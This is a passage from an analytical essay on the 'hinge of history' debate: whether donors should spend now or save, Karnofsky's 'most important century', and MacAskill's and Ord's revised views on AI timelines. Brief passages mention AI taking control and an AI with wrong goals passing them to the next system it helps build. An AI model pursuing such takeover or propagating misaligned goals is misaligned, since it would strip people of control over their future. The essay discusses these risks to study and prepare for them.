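Under this rule, living at the most influential time is neither sufficient nor necessary to justify spending now. If our time were twice as influential as any later one, a donor with a perfectly safe fund should still save. If people in 200 years will be three times as influential as we are, but the fund has a 2 per cent chance of disappearing every year, saving does only 3 × 0.12 = 0.36 times as much good as spending now. MacAskill recognises the need for a margin when he writes that the case for acting right away requires our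 lifetimes to be "far more influential" than the times after we die. HH is only a claim about rank, so a donor could be certain of it and still not know whether to spend or save.

The ranking is even less useful to a large foundation, because its opportunities get worse as it spends more. Suppose the good it does at a time is the scale factor multiplied by the square root of what it spends, as in the earlier example, and that savings grow sevenfold. If present and later opportunities are equally good, it should spend 12.5 per cent of its money now. If present opportunities are 5 per cent worse, it should spend about 11 per cent now, and if they are 5 per cent better, about 14 per cent. Moving our time from second place to first therefore barely changes the foundation's present budget.

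### Times that money can't reach

Greg Lewis argues that a donor need only compare the present with times to which she could pass resources. She can't send money to the Reformation, and she has almost no chance of getting it to somebody a million years from now, so the influence of people at those times makes no difference to what she should do.

MacAskill accepts this as far as action is concerned, but he thinks the wider comparison can still matter indirectly. A donor who doubts that ours is the most influential time ever should also doubt the strict story about superintelligence, and may spend her money differently. The past may also help her recognise good opportunities in the future. If the founding of the world religions was an unusually influential time, the birth of a new ideology might be one too, and a fund could wait for it.

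MacAskill also warns against being certain that money can't last more than a thousand years. If it did last, it might become a large fraction of the world's wealth, so even a very low chance of success could have great expected value. For example, a fund that starts with a millionth of the world's wealth and grows one point faster than the economy would own about 1.4 per cent of everything after a thousand years. At that rate it would own everything in under 1,500 years, so the advantage has to end at some point. But if the fund had a 1 per cent chance of being lost each year, it would have only a 1 in 23,000 chance of lasting a thousand years, which more than cancels the growth. With a 0.1 per cent chance of loss each year, its expected share would still grow about 5,000-fold. MacAskill's warning therefore matters only if somebody can build an institution far more durable than one with a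 1 per cent annual chance of loss.

Harris says that claims more modest than HH need less evidence but also have less evidence in their favour. One example is Restricted-HH, which covers only the next thousand years.

*Some initial thoughts* asks a question closer to the donor's own, which is whether this is a good time to spend. Suppose that at some point in the next thousand years there will be a 20-year period in which altruists should spend their savings. Before we look at any evidence, the chance that we are living in it is 20/1,000, or 1 in 50. That is low enough to make us sceptical, but evidence with a Bayes factor of 49 would raise it to even odds. The prior for Restricted-HH is far lower because that claim is about how we rank among everyone who will live in those thousand years, which a donor doesn't need to know.

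The reply concludes that starting probabilities no longer settle the matter once we look only a thousand years ahead, and that donors need a detailed analysis, perhaps beginning with Trammell's model. It adds that donors would probably want to spend something now even if they relied only on the 1 in 50 figure.

### An argument over Karnofsky's phrase

In *Forecasting transformative AI*, Karnofsky (2021) asked how strong the case for transformative AI arriving this century has to be before people should take it seriously. A critic objected in the comments that Karnofsky tended to conflate two very different claims, that transformative AI is coming this century and that this century is the most important one. The critic argued that even if AI brings a revolution at least as large as the industrial one, several more of that size may follow before there is a stable civilisation across the galaxy.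 The number of later revolutions could change the probability that ours is the most important century by a factor of ten, or perhaps a hundred, but it has little effect on what people should do now. The critic also thought that claims about what happens long after AI arrives are easy to dismiss as speculation, so Karnofsky would do better to argue that "AI will be really, really big" than that it will be bigger than anything that follows.

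Another reader thought it more likely than not that later revolutions would be as important as AI, but that AI might speed up change enough for many of them to happen in the same century. The reader drew a comparison with the thousand years after the industrial revolution. These are likely to be the most important millennium even if farming or AI mattered more than industry, because so much of the remaining growth and technological change will probably happen in them. The reader saw no real way to argue that the probability of our century being the most important is as low as 10 per cent.

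The disagreement is largely about how quickly major changes will come. Suppose AI arrives this century and is the first of ten revolutions of similar size. If the rest come one per century, ours has roughly a one in ten chance of being the most important century. If AI brings most of them before 2100, ours almost certainly is. Someone who gives the faster scenario a 50 per cent chance should put the overall chance that ours is the most important at 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.1, or 55 per cent. Even a 10 per cent chance of the faster scenario gives 19 per cent.

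Karnofsky agreed that the claims differ and pointed out that he had given them separate probabilities. He thought the literal claim still had decent odds, because AI could pack the events of many centuries into this one. The critic suggested comparing our century with the past instead, for instance by saying that it will bring more change than all the time since farming began. Karnofsky found the idea interesting but kept his phrase because he wanted it to be a wake-up call.

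They still disagreed about lock-in, which the critic considered less likely than Karnofsky did. The critic could imagine a transition to a post-human future this century that left a huge amount of progress for later centuries. Karnofsky didn't want his whole case to depend on lock-in, but he didn't want to leave it out either. He later wrote a separate Cold Takes post about it, *Weak point in “most important century”*.

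The critic seems right about somebody choosing whether to work on the dangers of AI. The first revolution is just as large and as much in need of care whether the other nine come quickly or slowly. But their timing matters a great deal to somebody with a fund. If they are spread over nine centuries, there may be a better opportunity later, and the money has time to grow. If AI could settle the outcome within ten years, the money has almost no time to grow. A fund that grows one point faster than the economy increases its share of the economy by only about 10 per cent over a decade, so a one in ten chance that the money comes too late is enough to cancel the gain.

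The critic also suggested that some past century might have been more important than ours, because people had better opportunities to influence AI during the world wars or the cold war. If so, Karnofsky's title is wrong. But the critic acknowledged that knowing this wouldn't help anyone decide what to do, since nobody can act in the past.

### When a risk is worth reducing anyway

Many decisions about large risks don't involve a choice between spending now and saving for another century. Suppose a health minister can spend £1 billion on a vaccine stockpile that lowers the chance of a plague killing ten million of her citizens by 0.1 percentage points. That saves 10,000 lives in expectation, at £100,000 each. If she would pay that much to save a life in a hospital, she should buy the stockpile, and she needn't ask how many later centuries will face worse plagues. Similarly, an engineer who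 knows how to make an AI system safer can't save this year's work for someone in 2226, except by training others or writing down what she knows.

A longtermist also doesn't have to believe that our time is the most influential to think such work is valuable. MacAskill argues that it is enough for our time to be relatively influential, as long as some of the things we can do have lasting effects that are good in expectation.

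A longtermist with a million pounds, however, can either spend it on reducing the risk now or save it for later. She would have no reason to change her plans if she learned that people a million years from now would be more influential than anyone alive today. But if she learned that people in 2100 would be twenty times as influential as we are, she should probably save the money, however dangerous our century is, unless she thought it very unlikely that both the money and the chance to influence the future would last until then.

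## Why people accept one claim and reject another

In his chapter, MacAskill argued that impartial altruists should generally invest their resources instead of trying to do good immediately. But in a 2025 interview with 80,000 Hours, he said that he now works on preparing for human-level AI and takes seriously the idea that it could arrive within three to five years. The interviewer, Rob Wiblin, asked what had become of his old scepticism, under a transcript heading that describes MacAskill as "wrong(ish)" about the hinge of history.

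People who disagree about whether our time is special may define the claim differently, start from different probabilities, expect different things to happen, or care about different outcomes. MacAskill has mainly changed what he expects to happen. Such a change can lead someone to expect a critical period much sooner without making the hinge of history claim likely.

### Different claims and different starting points

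In a 2022 chapter, MacAskill wrote that living on one planet, in a civilisation still tiny compared with what may follow, should cause "a major update in favour of HH" (the hinge of history hypothesis). He rejected HH anyway, because it requires us to be more influential than people who may live at equally unusual times. A reader could accept everything in the chapter and conclude that the most influential people may well live fairly early in history.

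Much of Ord's disagreement with MacAskill comes from their different starting probabilities. Raising the lower of Ord's starting probabilities, 2.5 per cent, to 10 per cent requires evidence about four times as likely if the claim is true as if it is false. The same evidence would raise the 1 in 100,000 that MacAskill tried out in 2019 only to about 1 in 23,000. So two people could agree on the strength of the evidence and still reach probabilities that differ by a factor of more than two thousand.

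Part of the gap again comes from definitions, since the two men gave probabilities to different claims. Mogensen's correction for futures with few people would narrow the gap further.

### Why MacAskill changed his mind

MacAskill told 80,000 Hours that there are two ways of reasoning about such questions, called the outside view and the inside view. On the outside view, we could live at any time, so it would be very surprising to find ourselves at the crucial one, and technological progress that has been steady for a century will probably continue much as before. On the inside view, you try to understand the mechanism that produces a trend, and sometimes you find that the trend is about to break.

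His first example is the start of the Covid pandemic. Suppose a city had ten cases in February 2020 and the number doubled every four days. Someone relying on base rates would note that the news had often reported new viruses, and none had closed the city's schools. Someone who projected the doubling forward would expect about 10,000 cases after forty days, and would see that normal life couldn't continue.

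MacAskill said that he wrote the argument in 2017, two years before publishing it, and had been informally checking since then which approach predicted better. He thought that certain people who reasoned from mechanisms had consistently been right about Covid, when a vaccine would arrive, solar power and progress in AI. Some of them had bet money on their views and earned far higher returns than the market. He acknowledged that superforecasters, people with exceptional records in forecasting contests, don't share many of his present views.

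The track record of these predictions bears on MacAskill's old suspicion that we believe in our own importance because we reason badly. Suppose you began by giving the people who made them a 20 per cent chance of being reliable about new technology. Reliable people would get each prediction right 80 per cent of the time, and unreliable people 40 per cent. Four correct predictions would then raise the chance that they are reliable to 80 per cent. But if they had also made three wrong predictions that nobody remembered, the chance would be about 13 per cent, lower than at the start. MacAskill said he wished he had kept the record more formally, which would have made wrong predictions harder to forget.

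The predictions he lists also came true within months or years. Nobody can check that soon whether a decision made in 2030 will still matter in a billion years, so a good record of predictions about solar power supports forecasts about AI much better than it supports a ranking of everyone who will ever live.

He also thinks the evidence about AI has improved. In 2022 he complained that the arguments were informal. By 2025 he could point to measured trends in computing power and algorithmic efficiency, and to models that did fairly well on tests of machine learning research, the ability he considers crucial.

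MacAskill's remaining reason is that companies are increasing their spending on AI so fast that it is going from a tiny fraction of the economy to quite a large one, which can happen only once. For example, if AI takes 0.1 per cent of the world economy and its share triples every year, the share reaches 73 per cent after six years and cannot triple again. If progress depends heavily on investment, he argues, the next five or ten years should bring more progress towards human-level AI than any other decade.

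His best argument in 2022, rapid economic growth, narrowed the period only to about ten thousand years. The argument from investment narrows it to about ten years, but it identifies the period when AI is most likely to arrive. If the spending boom ends and human-level AI still hasn't been built, the same argument is a reason to expect a longer wait.

### A century of progress in ten years

MacAskill now thinks it likely that AI will drive a hundred years' worth of technological progress in less than ten, a view he and Fin Moorhouse set out in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025). Human research effort grows by less than 5 per cent a year, but developers can run about 25 times as many AI systems of a given ability each year, because the computing power available for running them grows about 2.5-fold and its efficiency about tenfold. If AI ever did as much research as humans do,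 and these trends continued, total research effort would grow about thirteenfold in the following year.

To show what this might be like, they imagine the events of 1925 to 2025 happening within the decade after 1925. The Manhattan Project begins in October 1926, and the bomb falls on Hiroshima three months later. The Cuban missile crisis lasts 31 hours, and Arkhipov has less than an hour to talk his captain out of firing the torpedo. People would not think any faster, so it would be as if technology had developed at its usual pace while everyone was awake for only an hour and forty minutes a day.

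Progress wouldn't speed up equally in every field. Mathematics might advance much faster, while some experiments would take as long as they do now. MacAskill said in the interview that an ideal trial of how diet affects lifespan would take 70 years, so we might still not know which diet is best.

The paper is mainly about what it calls grand challenges, developments that force people to make important decisions that are hard to reverse. These include AI taking control, the people who control AI taking over, someone building new weapons of mass destruction, and the need to decide what rights digital beings have and who may own resources in space. The paper rejects the "all or nothing" view that everything depends on whether AI shares our values.

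The paper describes several decisions, made by many people, any of which might go well or badly. This differs somewhat from the lock-in story that MacAskill doubted in 2022, in which one machine's goals settle the whole future. A decade of separate decisions would still look like a single spike on a graph covering a billion years, but the spike's height would depend on how long the decisions lasted, and "hard to reverse" could mean a century or for ever.

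### What remains of the arguments against HH

The base-rate argument has at most been outweighed, not refuted, because nothing MacAskill said in the interview shows that the starting probability should have been higher. Expecting AI sooner can also raise the final probability only so far. Suppose that in 2019 he gave AI a 10 per cent chance of transforming the world this century, now gives it 80 per cent, and thinks our century could be the most influential only if that happens. If nothing else changed, the top of his old range for our century would rise from 1 per cent to 8 per cent. To go much higher, he would also have to become more confident that the transformation will be decisive and that people can steer it.

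His reply to the charge of bad reasoning comes closer to an answer, because he claims to have tested the reasoning. He also used to forecast that growth might well slow and keep people on Earth for many thousands of years. He has moved away from that forecast, which a century of progress in a decade would make much less likely to come true.

The argument that influence rises with knowledge is harder to rebut, and faster progress seems to strengthen it. If people learn as much between 2030 and 2040 as they normally would in a century, a donor in 2030 would have to wait only until 2040 for far better-informed people to spend her money, rather than until 2130, as she would have expected in 2022.

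MacAskill and Moorhouse agree that later AI systems could solve many of the problems for us. But they argue that some problems will arise before we have AI we can trust to solve them, and that some solutions work only if they are adopted in advance. For example, if two countries are racing to build superintelligence and neither knows who will win, each has a reason to sign an agreement to share power afterwards. Once one of them has won, it no longer has that reason, and the greater knowledge of later people won't restore it.

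This partly explains why someone living now could do things that later people can't, an explanation the case for HH lacked. MacAskill also told 80,000 Hours that he attended seminars for Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* in 2012 and 2013 and found them frustrating, because he thought such speculation would have little effect. He now considers the book enormously influential, and hopes that early work on other challenges could be too. But the example also suggests that a few people in 2012 had more influence over AI than most of those who work on it today.

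MacAskill still doesn't treat an early date for AI's arrival as proof of unusual influence. In *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026), a note they call rough, he and Mia Taylor separate the probability of a scenario from "leverage", the impact that a given strategy would have if the scenario came true. They wrote it for Forethought, the research organisation where he now works. The more probable date isn't always the one to plan for, because leverage may be higher in the less probable scenario. Suppose there is a 60 per cent chance that AI arrives in five years and a 40 per cent chance that it arrives in fifteen, and that an hour of work does 1 unit of good in the first case and 3 in the second. An hour spent on a project that helps only in the second case is then worth 1.2 units in expectation, against 0.6 for a project that helps only in the first.

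It is unclear whether he accepts HH. In the interview he said that the next five or ten years "really are a special time". He gave reasons for expecting AI soon and rapid change, but none for thinking that we are more influential than trillions of later people. His reasons fit Restricted-HH better, since agreements that people can make only before superintelligence would give us an advantage over everyone in the following thousand years. But to support even that claim, he would need to show that an extra unit of resources does an unusual amount of good now. His change of career is weak evidence either way, because one motive he gave was that the work suits a philosopher, which would be a good reason to do it even if people in the year 9000 will be far more influential.

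### On the Precipice without an explosion

Someone can think our time is extremely dangerous and still doubt the most dramatic forecasts about AI, as Ord does. In 80,000 Hours' *Where AGI timelines go wrong*, recorded in July 2026, Wiblin asked him whether AI that improves itself would lead to an intelligence explosion. Ord answered "No", then explained that he thinks an explosion is unlikely but credible.

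His main reason is that AI research involves far more than programming. Even if AI made programming instantaneous, he said, progress might not speed up much, because someone would still have to work out which new ideas could solve long-standing problems. He saw little evidence that AI could do this. If AI could replace human researchers completely, he would find an explosion "quite plausible", though progress might instead level off.

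Ord also distinguished today's situation from Yudkowsky's older picture of a program that improves itself too fast for anyone to intervene. Companies now describe a gradual process in which AI takes over more and more of the work of thousands of researchers. Ord thinks this looks somewhat safer, because people can watch it and correct mistakes.

But his claim about the Precipice doesn't depend on an explosion. Even a temporary acceleration could make AI more capable faster than people learn to control it. An AI with the wrong goals could pass them on to the next system it helps to build. Society might also skip the intermediate versions of the technology, whose smaller accidents would have revealed its dangers. And if a company with a one-year lead made five years of progress in one year, its rivals would be about five years behind, which could concentrate power in very few hands.

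Ord expects powerful AI later than people who predict superintelligence next year, but much sooner than he did in 2020, when he gave even odds that AI would surpass humanity within a century. According to Wiblin's summary of the interview, Ord's median date for transformative AI is now 2038. By this he means AI that is capable of taking over the world and has at least doubled the speed of scientific progress. He said he couldn't rule out its arrival within nine months.

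He expects a further delay before even a superintelligent system transforms the world. He compares such a system to a brilliant new graduate who would outshine every other applicant for an entry-level job but isn't ready to run Apple. Learning to do senior jobs might take from six months to twenty years, depending on the job. If so, the decisive period could spread over several decades, and people not yet born might have as much influence over it as we do, though it would still be a Precipice.

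A slower arrival also leaves more time for people to gain the wisdom Ord hopes for. He struggled to make that hope convincing in 2020 but now gives better examples. He said that intellectuals a century ago generally assumed people would redesign their descendants as soon as they knew how. People have since gained much of that ability, but they came to think using it was wrong, and hardly anyone does. During the Cold War, the superpowers proved to each other that they had destroyed bombers by sawing them in half where the other side's spy planes could see. Ord thinks America and China could eventually agree not to build superintelligence, once the danger is plain to both. His examples show that people have sometimes declined to use a power they had, though they don't refute Thorstad's doubts that the risk will fall far enough.

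Forecasts can also differ without leading to different plans. When Patel brought Kokotajlo and Erdil together, they agreed that the gap between their probabilities for an intelligence explosion before 2029 was not huge, because even Erdil's 20 per cent was high enough to justify a serious plan. They also disagreed about how well AI systems would treat people once those systems were far more numerous and powerful than we are. That forecast matters to Ord's claim at least as much as the date does, since AI that arrives early and treats everyone well would not be a catastrophe.

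### Surviving and living well

People who agree on every forecast may still disagree about what is at stake. In 2025 MacAskill published *Better Futures*, a series of essays on how good the future will be if humanity survives. According to the Future of Life Institute's *We're Not Ready for AGI (with Will MacAskill)*, the essays argue that improving the future's quality deserves as much priority as preventing catastrophe.

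A calculation shows how someone might reach this view. Suppose humanity has a five in six chance of surviving, and that if it does, the future will be only 10 per cent as good as it could be. The expected value of the future, as a share of the best possible one, is then 5/6 × 0.1, or about 0.083. Raising the chance of survival by one percentage point adds 0.01 × 0.1 = 0.001. Raising the expected quality by one point, from 10 to 11 per cent, adds 5/6 × 0.01, or about 0.0083, about eight times as much. But if the future would instead be 80 per cent as good as it could be, the two gains are almost equal.

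Which claim people accept depends heavily on how good they expect the future to be by default, which is partly a question about values. People who think nearly any happy and free society would be close to the best will worry mostly about extinction. Others think such a society could still miss most of what matters, perhaps by mistreating digital beings without realising it, and they will worry much more about which values prevail.

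A person of the second sort can accept Ord's estimate of one in six and still think that existential catastrophe, as he defines it, is the smaller problem, because his definition excludes a free civilisation that makes poor use of its future. She may also find Karnofsky's Meaning 2 more important than Parfit's hinge. If this century locks in the values of the galaxy, she would consider it decisive even if nobody is in danger of dying.

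The objection to her view is that extinction is permanent, whereas improvements may not last. If later generations would have corrected our mistakes anyway, or will undo our reforms, then improving values now achieves little in the long run. In the calculation above, a one-point improvement in quality beats a one-point improvement in survival only if it has more than a 12 per cent chance of lasting. If the future would be 80 per cent as good as possible by default, that chance must be above 96 per cent. Both figures assume that the two improvements are equally hard to achieve. Putting quality first therefore makes the case depend more on lock-in, which Karnofsky concedes is a weak point.

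Crooked Timber complained about *What We Owe the Future* that nobody has authorised these people to shape humanity's values. That complaint also applies more strongly to work on improving the future than to work on survival, because almost everyone wants humanity to survive but people disagree deeply about what would make the future good. MacAskill complained to 80,000 Hours that the companies building human-level AI have no vision of a good society shared by humans and trillions of AI beings, and admitted that he has "no clue" what such a society would look like either.

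Someone can work on the quality of the future without choosing its values. MacAskill and Moorhouse recommend spreading data centres and the supply of computer chips across democratic countries, so that no one can gain power that is hard to take back. If lock-in is a real possibility, that would be worth doing even for someone who doesn't know which values should win.
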